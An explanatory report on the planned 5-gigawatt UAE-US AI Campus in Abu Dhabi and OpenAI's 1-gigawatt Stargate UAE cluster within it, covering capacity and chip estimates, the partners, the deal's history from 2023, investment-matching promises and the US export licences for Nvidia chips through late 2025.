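# OpenAI and the 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi

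## What the campus is and who does what in it

The UAE-US AI Campus is a 5-gigawatt group of data centers that the United Arab Emirates plans to build in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is the intended user of the first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE. The two countries unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump. A day later, Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI would probably be one of the "primary anchor tenants", that the cloud company Oracle was also involved, and that OpenAI's part was not yet final (republished in Energy Connects as *OpenAI, Oracle to Help UAE Develop Massive Data Center*, 2025). OpenAI and five partners announced Stargate UAE on 22 May. As of December 2026, the cluster is still under construction. The 18 November update of *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data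 centers, put its running capacity at zero. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, but in late October G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the project, had still given no exact date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE is revising its plan for the rest of the campus after Iranian attacks on the Gulf and will probably spread it over several sites, according to a Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

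### Three sizes, one inside another

Press accounts variously give the project's size as 5 gigawatts, 1 gigawatt or 200 megawatts. The whole campus is 5 gigawatts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing is for American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud services, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon) and for other cloud providers that win approval. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus. The 200 megawatts are the first part of that cluster and make up 4% of the campus.

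Sources use "first phase" for two different amounts of capacity. The Commerce Department uses "Phase 1" for the whole gigawatt, and Reuters used "first phase" the same way in September 2026. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, used "first phase" in December 2025 for the 200 megawatts alone. A report that the first phase is on schedule can therefore refer to either amount.

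OpenAI's announced share of the campus is 1 gigawatt. One of Bloomberg's sources said in May 2025 that several firms would divide the 5 gigawatts. By that October, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). OpenAI's share is slightly smaller than its first Stargate campus in the United States, which Bloomberg said was expected to be 1.2 gigawatts.

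The area of the site is uncertain. The official figure is 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), but The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gave 19.2 square kilometres. Nobody has publicly explained the difference.

### What a gigawatt of data center is

Companies describe AI data centers by electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. The gigawatt figure is the maximum rate at which the equipment can draw electricity. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, would supply a mid-sized city such as San Diego, according to Epoch AI. Actual use is lower, typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because some machines are idle or down for maintenance.

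A data center's capacity can mean either its IT power, which is what the computers draw, or its total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that total facility power at peak load is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another figure.

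About 41% of the electricity used by a data center with Nvidia's GB200 systems reaches the AI chips, according to Epoch AI's calculation from the systems' specifications. The GB200 is the generation before the one meant for Abu Dhabi. For each kilowatt the chips use, their servers draw 1.53 kilowatts in total, because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. Switches and management machines outside the servers add 14%, and cooling and losses add another 40% to that total. The site therefore draws 2.44 kilowatts for every kilowatt the chips use.

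The partners' announcements did not specify whether Stargate UAE's gigawatt is IT power or total power. Epoch AI treats it as IT power, in which case the finished cluster would need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts from its power plants. If the partners meant total power, only some 710 to 830 megawatts would be left for the computers. Reuters' figure of $30 billion for the cluster's cost is weak evidence for total power, because Epoch AI's cost model typically gives $30 billion per gigawatt of total power and $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. But Reuters did not break its figure down, and such a round number could match the model by coincidence.

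How steadily a data center draws power depends partly on whether it is used for training or inference. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using an enormous body of data, with thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer people's requests. *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026), from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, notes that training clusters often stay near their peak power for long periods, while inference tends to behave more like ordinary computing.

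The project's backers have stressed its use for inference. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles of the site, up to half the world's population. Being close to users shortens the delay before an answer arrives only slightly, because light in a glass fibre covers 2,000 miles in about 16 milliseconds, while a chatbot can take several seconds to write a reply. The case for Abu Dhabi therefore has to rest at least as much on the available power, money and land. The cluster could also be used for training, since the same Nvidia chips can do both.

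### From megawatts to chips

American export licences count chips and the builders count megawatts, so it helps to have a rate of exchange. Epoch AI puts the first 200 megawatts at about 253,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. The chips meant for Stargate UAE belong to Nvidia's newer GB300 systems. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72 and lists 720 petaflops per rack in 8-bit arithmetic, or 10 per chip (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). For a single H100, Nvidia lists 3.958. The rest is division:

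- 10 ÷ 3.958 ≈ 2.53 H100-equivalents per GB300 chip
- 253,000 ÷ 2.53 ≈ 100,000 chips
- 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 100,000 chips = 2 kilowatts per chip

The answer may be so round because Epoch AI started from the reported export agreements for 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, which its page on the site also mentions. If so, the 2 kilowatts per chip is partly an assumption, but the previous model, the GB200, offers a check. Nvidia says a GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts. That is 1.7 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips, or 1.9 with Epoch AI's allowance for switches and management machines, so 2 kilowatts is close enough for a rough estimate.

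IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, a post on the engineering society's blog, claims that a gigawatt can run roughly a million top-end Nvidia chips and their cooling. That figure is too high, because it leaves 1 kilowatt per chip, less than a GB200 rack uses per chip before cooling. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 500,000 GB300 chips, and the full 5 gigawatts would run 2.5 million.

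The conversion has some catches:

- It assumes IT power. If the 200 megawatts include cooling, the number of chips falls to somewhere between 71,000 and 83,000.
- "Chip" here means a single graphics processor (GPU), the part that does the AI calculations. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two of these to an ordinary processor, and a count of modules would come out at half the number. Epoch AI has found that industry figures for the GB200 usually count single GPUs.
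- H100-equivalents do not scale with megawatts across chip generations. Five times 253,000 is about 1.27 million, yet Epoch AI projects 2.02 million for the full gigawatt. It expects the other 800 megawatts around the start of 2028, and it picks the likely chip type by opening date, so it has presumably assumed faster chips for them.

### The partners

The six companies behind Stargate UAE divided most of the work among themselves in a joint statement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The table also includes two points from the press. IEEE ComSoc's post, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, says G42 is paying for the buildings, and The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) names Khazna as the developer.

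| Company | Part in Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| G42 | Leads the project and pays for the buildings |
| Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company | Builds the data centers |
| OpenAI | Operates the cluster with Oracle, and is its intended user |
| Oracle | Operates the cluster with OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Supplies the GB300 systems |
| Cisco | Supplies networking and security |
| SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor | Partner, with no stated task |

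The table doesn't show who will buy the chips, which are part of the largest cost. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power requires about $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works, and $26 billion for servers and networking. G42 has said it will pay for the buildings, which covers less than a third of the total. Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips too, but says Oracle might acquire them instead. Whoever buys the chips will also hold the part of the project that Washington most wants to track.

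Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. He also chairs the government's council on AI and advanced technology and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI investment company. MGX is not one of the six partners, although Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that it was considering joining the campus project. It had already invested in OpenAI in the $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024, and it is also an investor in the original Stargate, the programme of American data centers that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon therefore controls the campus's landlord, G42, and chairs an investor in its tenant, OpenAI.

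### What an anchor tenant does

The term comes from commercial property. A shopping mall's developer has to spend heavily before any rent comes in, and lenders worry about empty floors. A department store that signs a long lease early gives the developer a predictable income to borrow against and draws smaller shops. Data centers work in much the same way, except that a single customer may take an entire building or site. OpenAI was already filling this role in Texas. The day before the Stargate UAE announcement, a developer said it had secured $11.6 billion to expand a data center planned for OpenAI there.

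Abu Dhabi differs from Texas because G42 has a rich state behind it and probably depends less on what banks think of its tenants. G42's harder problem was getting permission. The campus is of little use without advanced American chips, which need Washington's approval, and the two governments had agreed to reserve the computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so G42 could not rent the halls to just anyone who would pay. A well-known American company willing to take the first gigawatt met those terms, and G42 could point to it when courting other American firms.

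How firmly OpenAI is committed as the anchor tenant depends on the contract, but neither OpenAI nor its partners published a lease, a rent or a minimum term when they announced the cluster. According to IEEE ComSoc's post, they had not yet finalized anything beyond the first 200 megawatts.

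## How OpenAI came to the project, 2023 to May 2025

OpenAI and G42 had been partners for a year and a half when the campus was announced. In October 2023, during the GITEX technology fair in Dubai, G42 announced that it would build products on OpenAI's models for banks, energy companies, hospitals and public services in the UAE and the region. Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Abu Dhabi's G42* noted that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

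Most of the announcement concerned software, but G42 also promised to prioritize running OpenAI's models for users in the region within its own computing capacity. The models would run on Azure, the cloud service of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest backer and main supplier of computing. Stargate UAE has much the same arrangement, in which an Emirati company puts up the buildings and OpenAI uses them to serve people nearby, but Oracle has taken Microsoft's place and the capacity has grown to a gigawatt.

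### Microsoft's stake in G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft said it had worked out the deal in close consultation with the U.S. and UAE governments (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). The two companies also announced an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that committed them to AI safety and security standards (PR Newswire, *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*, 2024).

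G42 had to loosen its ties to China to get this far. It sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems. These changes won it an American investor, but not everyone trusted it. In May 2025 the Bloomberg report in Energy Connects still described G42 as a company "with historic ties to China".

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for, alone or with other partners. Even 10 times more capacity would need large customers besides Microsoft.

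### Altman's plans for the Gulf and for America

In late 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began pitching a worldwide building programme, much bigger than that year's partnership, to Emirati investors, Asian chipmakers and officials in Washington. Nine people close to the talks described the pitch to The New York Times for *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Originally, the UAE would pay for several chip factories, which can cost up to $43 billion each, and OpenAI and others would put the extra chips into new data centers. Altman and his colleagues discussed building the data centers in the UAE, which had electricity to spare.

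Two people briefed on a meeting in Taiwan said Altman had told executives of the chipmaker TSMC that he needed $7 trillion, 36 chip factories and additional data centers. Thirty-six factories at $43 billion each would cost about $1.5 trillion, leaving most of the money for something else, presumably the data centers. OpenAI denied ever considering a project of several trillion dollars and said it was exploring "hundreds of billions".

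The plan ran into opposition in Washington, where some officials and members of Congress feared that building in the UAE would give China access to the technology. OpenAI could not ignore them because it needed export approval for the chips, so it tried other countries. A Japanese official laughed when OpenAI asked for 5 gigawatts, according to a person familiar with the meeting. In Germany, the company looked into a North Sea site that could draw on 7 gigawatts of offshore wind. Altman eventually decided to build in America first to win over the US government.

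He made that case at the White House in September 2024, at a meeting that Gibson Dunn's *Biden Administration AI Data Center Push* dates to the 12th. OpenAI gave officials a study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny", which argued for 5-gigawatt data centers in various states. Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc* later described the contents. OpenAI estimated that one such site would:

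- cost $100 billion and bring in $40 billion a year, in 2028 dollars
- hold about two million GPUs
- employ about 4,000 people once running, and 14,000 on average during construction

These numbers work out at $20 billion per gigawatt and 2.5 kilowatts per chip, which are useful figures for judging the Abu Dhabi plans. The power per chip fits the estimate of 2 kilowatts of IT power for each GB300 chip, once cooling and losses are added. The cost per gigawatt is a third below Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

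Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* reported two energy executives' doubts about building at this scale. Joe Dominguez, who runs the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, said he had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of these sites and that, "as an engineer", he did not believe it was feasible. John Ketchum of the power company NextEra Energy thought that some places in the United States could fit one gigawatt but that finding a site for five would take work. An OpenAI source told Data Center Dynamics that the 5 gigawatts were "illustrative" of the scale needed and not a definite target.

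Altman had not given up on the Gulf, and at the same White House meeting he warned that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would. Later that month President Joe Biden received the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, and the two told their officials to draft a memorandum on AI cooperation.

Eight months later the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus, the same size that OpenAI had proposed for American states. Abu Dhabi may have taken the number from OpenAI, which had discussed its plans with Emirati investors, but nobody involved has said so. Other tech companies were also asking for 5-gigawatt sites, and NextEra had received such requests by June 2024.

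### Emirati money in OpenAI

OpenAI discussed its building plans with investors including MGX, which the UAE set up in 2024 with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners. MGX was also a possible investor in OpenAI itself, which badly needed cash. The New York Times reported that OpenAI was taking in a little over $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion.

OpenAI closed its $6.6 billion funding round on 2 October 2024. The round valued the company at $157 billion, roughly double its February valuation, as Mathews (2024) reported in *IT'S OFFICIAL*. Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in OpenAI's record $6.6 billion fundraise* called MGX a "significant investor" in the round.

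MGX then also invested in OpenAI's data centers. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published on 21 January, lists MGX as one of Stargate's four initial equity funders, alongside SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI. Stargate was to spend $500 billion in the United States over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. MGX, an Emirati state investor, was therefore already helping to pay for OpenAI's American sites four months before the UAE promised to do so as part of the Abu Dhabi deal.

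This did not oblige the UAE to choose OpenAI as a tenant. MGX was also a large investor when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $6 billion in December 2024.

### The chip rule and the campaign against it

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. The rule let close allies buy chips almost freely, barred sales to countries such as China, and limited how much computing power a large middle group, including the UAE, could import. According to CSIS, Emirati officials accepted that the United States had security reasons for export controls but resented how it applied them and how it classified the UAE.

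*Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, a Wall Street Journal article by Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown, describes how Sheikh Tahnoon led the UAE's effort to lobby the new administration. Emirati officials promised huge investments in the United States and courted American chief executives. They also prepared a site that could eventually hold 5 gigawatts of data centers for American companies. *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* (Brown, 2025) adds that the officials used $2 billion of cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family business, to invest in a crypto company.

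After Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House in March 2025, it announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. It did not explain how the investments would add up to that sum. Some of the deals were old, as Reuters' *UAE commits to $1.4-T US investment, says White House* pointed out, and only one seemed to be completely new.

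According to people familiar with the negotiations, the March visit also led the Trump administration to give the go-ahead for a deal that would let the UAE buy far more chips and would include a data center for an American AI company. G42 picked OpenAI for this first data center and worked out the terms with it, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Mattioli and colleagues do not explain the choice. G42's existing partnership with OpenAI probably helped. OpenAI's standing with Trump, who had presented Stargate with Altman in January, may have helped too.

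Trump withdrew the Biden rule on 13 May 2025, the day he landed in Riyadh on his first overseas tour of the new term (Powers 2026, *Nvidia in the Gulf*). The deal with the UAE was well advanced by then, so the withdrawal removed an obstacle that the administration had already decided to get around. G42 still needed export licences to get any chips.

### 15 May: a campus without a named tenant

The U.S. Commerce Department announced the campus on 15 May, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi. It said G42 would build the campus and operate it with "several US companies", which it did not name. On the same day, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a long list of Emirati deals with Boeing, Qualcomm, Amazon Web Services and others. The list mentioned an AI agreement between the two governments, but not OpenAI or the campus.

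OpenAI's name was probably missing because of a dispute with Musk, who had co-founded the company with Altman in 2015, left in 2018 after a power struggle, and later sued it. Shortly before the tour, Musk learned that Altman was going and that a deal in the UAE was in the works. White House officials told Mattioli and colleagues that he was angry and decided to come too. On a call with G42, he warned that Trump would never approve the plan unless it included xAI.

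After Musk complained, Trump and his officials reviewed the terms and went ahead. But the announcement came a week later than the parties had first hoped, which would put the original date at about 15 May. A source for CNBC's *Musk Altman AI rivalry is complicating Trump's dealmaking in Middle East* (2025) likewise blamed the dispute for a delay of several days. Unfinished negotiations may also have contributed. Bloomberg reported that officials were still negotiating AI deals during the visit, and the partners had not settled some details of Stargate UAE by the end of May.

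Musk's company xAI was on a shortlist of American companies with conditional approval to buy chips under the new agreement between the governments. People familiar with the deal considered xAI a likely candidate for a later site on the campus.

### 16 May: what Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg's report of 16 May filled in the missing name. Its sources were anonymous because the plans were not public, and OpenAI declined to comment. Oracle, G42, MGX and the Commerce Department did not reply. The reporters indicated how many people stood behind most of the claims, which makes it possible to see which ones were better supported:

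- Several people expected OpenAI to be "one of the primary anchor tenants" of the 5-gigawatt campus. They said that its participation was not final but that an announcement might come soon.
- Two people said that Oracle was involved and would help develop at least part of the first phase. Bloomberg added this in an update.
- Two people described the campus as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme.
- One person said that several firms would share the 5 gigawatts.
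- One person said that MGX was considering joining the project and that other American partners might too.

Other outlets soon dropped the qualifications. Digital Watch's *OpenAI, G42 plan world's largest AI data facility* called OpenAI "the anchor tenant" and compared all 5 gigawatts with the 1.2 gigawatts of OpenAI's site in Texas. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi would be bigger than Monaco* (Loizos, 2025) kept the phrase "a primary anchor tenant", but its headline attributed the entire campus to OpenAI. Anyone who read only these articles would have thought OpenAI was taking five times the capacity it announced six days later.

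Bloomberg also noted the irony that OpenAI had asked the Biden administration to support 5-gigawatt sites in America, but was now joining a project of that size abroad before it had started one at home. Some officials in Washington were worried about this.

### 22 May: what OpenAI and its partners announced

OpenAI and its five partners announced Stargate UAE on 22 May. The table compares their statements with Bloomberg's report.

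| Point | Bloomberg's sources, 16 May | The partners, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's role | One of the primary anchor tenants; not final | Operator of a 1-gigawatt cluster, with Oracle |
| Rest of the campus | Several firms to share it | No names |
| Oracle | To help develop at least part of the first phase | To operate the cluster with OpenAI |
| Link to Stargate | Campus is part of the programme | The cluster is the first Stargate site abroad |
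| MGX | Considering taking part | Not among the partners |
| Other American firms | Might join | Nvidia and Cisco |
| First opening | No date | 200 megawatts in 2026 |
| Emirati money for American sites | MGX plans to contribute to Stargate | UAE investment promised, without an amount |

The announcement confirmed most of Bloomberg's report. OpenAI and Oracle were both involved, and the project was part of Stargate. MGX was the exception, but Bloomberg's source had said only that MGX was considering the idea.

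Bloomberg had reported the capacity of the campus but not OpenAI's share of it. The main change was that the partners now put this share at 1 gigawatt, a fifth of the total. They used the Stargate name only for this cluster. They had settled only its first 200 megawatts, and the rest was still intended.

The partners also described OpenAI's position differently. Neither OpenAI nor the joint statement published by SoftBank Group used the word "tenant". The joint statement called OpenAI an operator, which means it would run the machines but doesn't establish who would rent them or who would have to pay if they stood idle. "Anchor tenant" may still be a fair description of the arrangement, but it was never the partners' term, and Bloomberg's sources did not explain what OpenAI would have to commit to.

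The companies also left out the price. Brown noted that similar American projects cost well over $10 billion. *OpenAI says it will build massive data centers in the UAE* (New York Times, 2025) suggested $20 billion, based on OpenAI's estimate from the previous year. The newspaper also reported that other companies would build the remaining 4 gigawatts, but could not find out which ones.

OpenAI presented the deal as a model for other countries. It was the first agreement under OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company had started earlier that month to help governments build AI infrastructure in coordination with Washington. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in the first phase, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was due to leave for Asia the following week to look for more. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told Axios that the aim was to bring as many countries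 as possible "onto the U.S. rails" (*OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi*, 2025). This aim matched Altman's 2024 argument that countries like the UAE would turn to China if America refused them.

### The promise to invest in American sites

OpenAI described the partnership as "dual investments", meaning the cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. The American investment made the deal easier to defend in Washington, because the administration could say that every data center in the Gulf would bring another one to the United States. OpenAI did not say how much the Emiratis would invest there. The joint statement was even vaguer, saying only that "UAE entities" would expand their investments in American digital infrastructure, in projects such as Stargate.

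Officials gave a ratio for the size of the data centers, while journalists reported one for the money invested. According to the White House, the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used nearly the same words on social media a few days later. Axios and The New York Times reported that for each dollar that went into the Emirati project, another would go into American sites. The Times attributed this to OpenAI.

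The two ratios can lead to very different bills. If G42 paid only for the buildings for a gigawatt of data centers in Abu Dhabi and someone else bought the computers, G42 would pay about $12 billion of the $38 billion total in Epoch AI's cost model.

- If G42 has to match its dollars, it owes the United States $12 billion. That buys about a third of a gigawatt, computers included ($12 billion ÷ $38 billion ≈ 0.32).
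- If it has to match the size, it owes a full gigawatt, which costs $38 billion.

The gap shrinks if G42 can count computers that other companies buy for the American site, or if it only has to lend part of the money. The White House's wording may allow both, since "finance" does not have to mean paying for the whole project. But people familiar with the arrangement told Mattioli and colleagues that G42 would have to fund a project of "similar size" in the United States, which sounds closer to paying for all of it.

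The only dollar figure for the promise came from a single unnamed source, who told Axios that the new investments through G42 could total $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion each in the Gulf and the United States. The Gulf share is too little for a complete gigawatt, even at OpenAI's figure of $20 billion a gigawatt. It could pay for the buildings alone, which, by Epoch AI's model, would cost roughly $8.5 billion to $10 billion if Stargate UAE's gigawatt is total power. But it is also close to the model's estimate of $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts with all their computers. So the source may have meant the buildings for the whole cluster or a finished first fifth of it, and the amount that the UAE would owe for the rest depends on which.

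Matching the full 5-gigawatt campus in size would cost $100 billion at OpenAI's estimate and $190 billion at Epoch AI's, if the capacity is IT power. That would be 7 to 14% of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had pledged in March. The money might not be new, since the White House wrote that the AI agreement "supports" the earlier pledge, which suggests that the data centers count towards the $1.4 trillion. No one said whether MGX's existing stake in Stargate would count.

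OpenAI also had no guaranteed share of the matching dollars. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* reported that they would go into Stargate, but it also said the whole gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would open in 2026, so it is not reliable on the details. The White House spoke of American data centers in general, and the joint statement and the Axios report described Stargate as only one possible destination. The UAE could keep its promise to Washington by building for one of OpenAI's competitors.

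G42 had little data center capacity in the United States. Its subsidiary Core42 ran a 10-megawatt data center in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. The research firm thought the New York campus could pass 200 megawatts in 2026. That would roughly match the first part of Stargate UAE, if the UAE is allowed to count existing sites. The White House set no deadline for matching the rest.

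## The wait for chips, June 2025 to May 2026

G42 needed the US government's permission to install Nvidia's chips in Abu Dhabi, though not to construct the buildings. After the campus was announced, G42 waited six months for its own approval and almost six more for a delivery of chips.

### Why the campus needed a licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. After Trump withdrew the Biden chip rule in May 2025, older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) traces the requirement to the UAE's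 place in Country Group D:4, one of the groups into which BIS sorts countries.

The licence requirement covers direct shipments, re-exports from third countries and transfers inside the UAE, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Without a licence, G42 could not legally have bought chips from a dealer in Asia or taken over a rack that Microsoft had already imported. American companies also needed licences, even for their own data centers, so OpenAI's nationality did not exempt Stargate UAE.

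An applicant has to send BIS the purchase orders for the AI chips, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as security measures, regular reports and limits on who may use the chips. Without limits on use, a customer in China could use the chips remotely by renting computing time in Abu Dhabi. The licences for the UAE restricted this kind of remote access, according to Just Security.

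Chinese chips could not replace Nvidia's at this scale. A gigawatt of data center capacity takes about 500,000 Nvidia chips. In mid-2025 Huawei was offering potential customers in the UAE a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, plus remote access to better systems in China, according to a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

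### Official and reported terms

The best-known figure from the May 2025 deal, that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, does not appear in the official texts. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* covers the campus, its first gigawatt, security standards and a joint working group. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025) noted at the time that American officials had not said which chips the campus would use.

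The number came from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg published it on 13 May in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), and a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025) added details two days later. Both reports described a draft that could still change.

| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| A 1-gigawatt data center, as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus | Official |
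| American companies to operate the data centers | Official |
| Checks on customers, and protections against diverting American technology | Official |
| Emirati backing for American data centers at least as large | Official |
| A working group within 30 days | Official |
| Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, starting in 2025 | Reported |
| A fifth of them for G42, the rest for American companies in the UAE | Reported |
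| A term running at least through 2027, possibly to 2030 | Reported |
| Emirati investment to match chip shipments dollar for dollar | Reported |

The dollar-for-dollar term in Bloomberg's October article is a third version of the matching promise. Because the computers cost more than the buildings around them, this version would cost the UAE more than matching G42's buildings but less than matching the whole site.

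The 500,000 chips were a ceiling, and each purchase still needed a licence, although SemiAnalysis called the figure a "guaranteed import quota". Sacks said on the record that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, which came close to confirming the split.

The computing power the quota would bring depended on which chips counted. One of Reuters' sources said that a working group would define an "advanced" chip later, along with the security requirements. A quota counted in chips allows more computing power with each generation, because newer chips are faster. Bloomberg's sources expected G42 to get computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 100,000 GB300 chips a year for three years would equal only 760,000 H100s. The sources may have assumed faster chips in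 later years or a longer deal, since four to six years of GB300s would give almost exactly their range.

### The summer of 2025

The two governments had apparently agreed on a number before agreeing on the conditions. Bloomberg later reported that some officials in Washington thought the May accord lacked detailed security terms for chips going to a country with close ties to Beijing.

A few weeks after Trump's trip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data center and the cloud service. Stargate UAE seemed to meet this condition, since OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it and in May Lutnick had named both as examples of approved companies, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). G42's own cloud business met it less easily, although G42 was supposed to get a fifth of the chips.

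In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were discussing whether to cut off G42's direct access to chips. Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips* described this as a Commerce Department plan not to approve any chips for the company. But according to the Journal's text, which a reader copied into the comments under IEEE ComSoc's post, the department might approve chips for G42 in the future, and many of the people involved expected the deal to go through eventually. A spokesman for Lutnick said everything was on schedule.

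The campus might still have gone ahead if G42 had been cut out, because American companies could have imported the other 400,000 chips a year and installed them in G42's buildings. But G42 would have become mainly a landlord, and it wanted to own chips and sell computing itself.

Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives repeatedly travelled to Washington that year to make their case. They had little new to offer on security because G42's safeguards already met industry standards, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The company was also adding computing capacity in the United States and working with other American chipmakers, including AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm.

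An American official told Bloomberg that the first licences came only after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investments in the United States. That may explain the wait until autumn, but not why the first licences excluded G42. The doubts about G42 itself are a better explanation for its exclusion.

### The first licences go to American companies

Microsoft says that in September 2025 it became the first company under Trump to get licences to ship chips to the UAE. The licences covered GB300 chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia model from 2020. Microsoft had already brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under Biden.

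Microsoft did not say how many GB300s the licences covered. By Nvidia's listed speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, one GB300 chip is about as fast as eight A100s, so the licences would cover roughly 7,500 chips, which would draw 15 megawatts. Microsoft said the chips were for its data centers across the country and did not mention the campus.

On 10 October, Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies with projects in the UAE, but none for G42. Its sources would name only one of the companies, Oracle.

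Oracle's inclusion matters for OpenAI because the two companies are partners in running Stargate UAE. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt, so equipping the first 200 megawatts would cost about $5.2 billion. "Several billion dollars" could therefore have paid for much of the first phase. But the sum also covered other companies, possibly including Microsoft, and nobody said how much of it was Oracle's or which sites the chips were for.

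### 35,000 chips for G42

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department reversed its reported position of July and approved chips for G42 directly. Under its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS was still discussing with them.

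The approval covered about a third of what G42 had reportedly been promised for a single year. At 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, the different quantities work out as follows:

| Chips | Power | Compared with Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000, approved for G42 in November 2025 | 70 MW | 35% of the first 200 MW |
| 100,000, G42's reported yearly share | 200 MW | One phase a year |
| 400,000, the reported yearly share of American companies | 800 MW | Four phases a year |
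| 500,000, the whole reported yearly quota | 1,000 MW | The entire cluster in a year |

At 500,000 chips a year and 2 kilowatts per chip, the UAE could have filled all 5 gigawatts of the campus in five years. Estimates by Lennart Heim of the Rand Corporation, a think tank, and by the Middle East Institute imply the same power use per chip.

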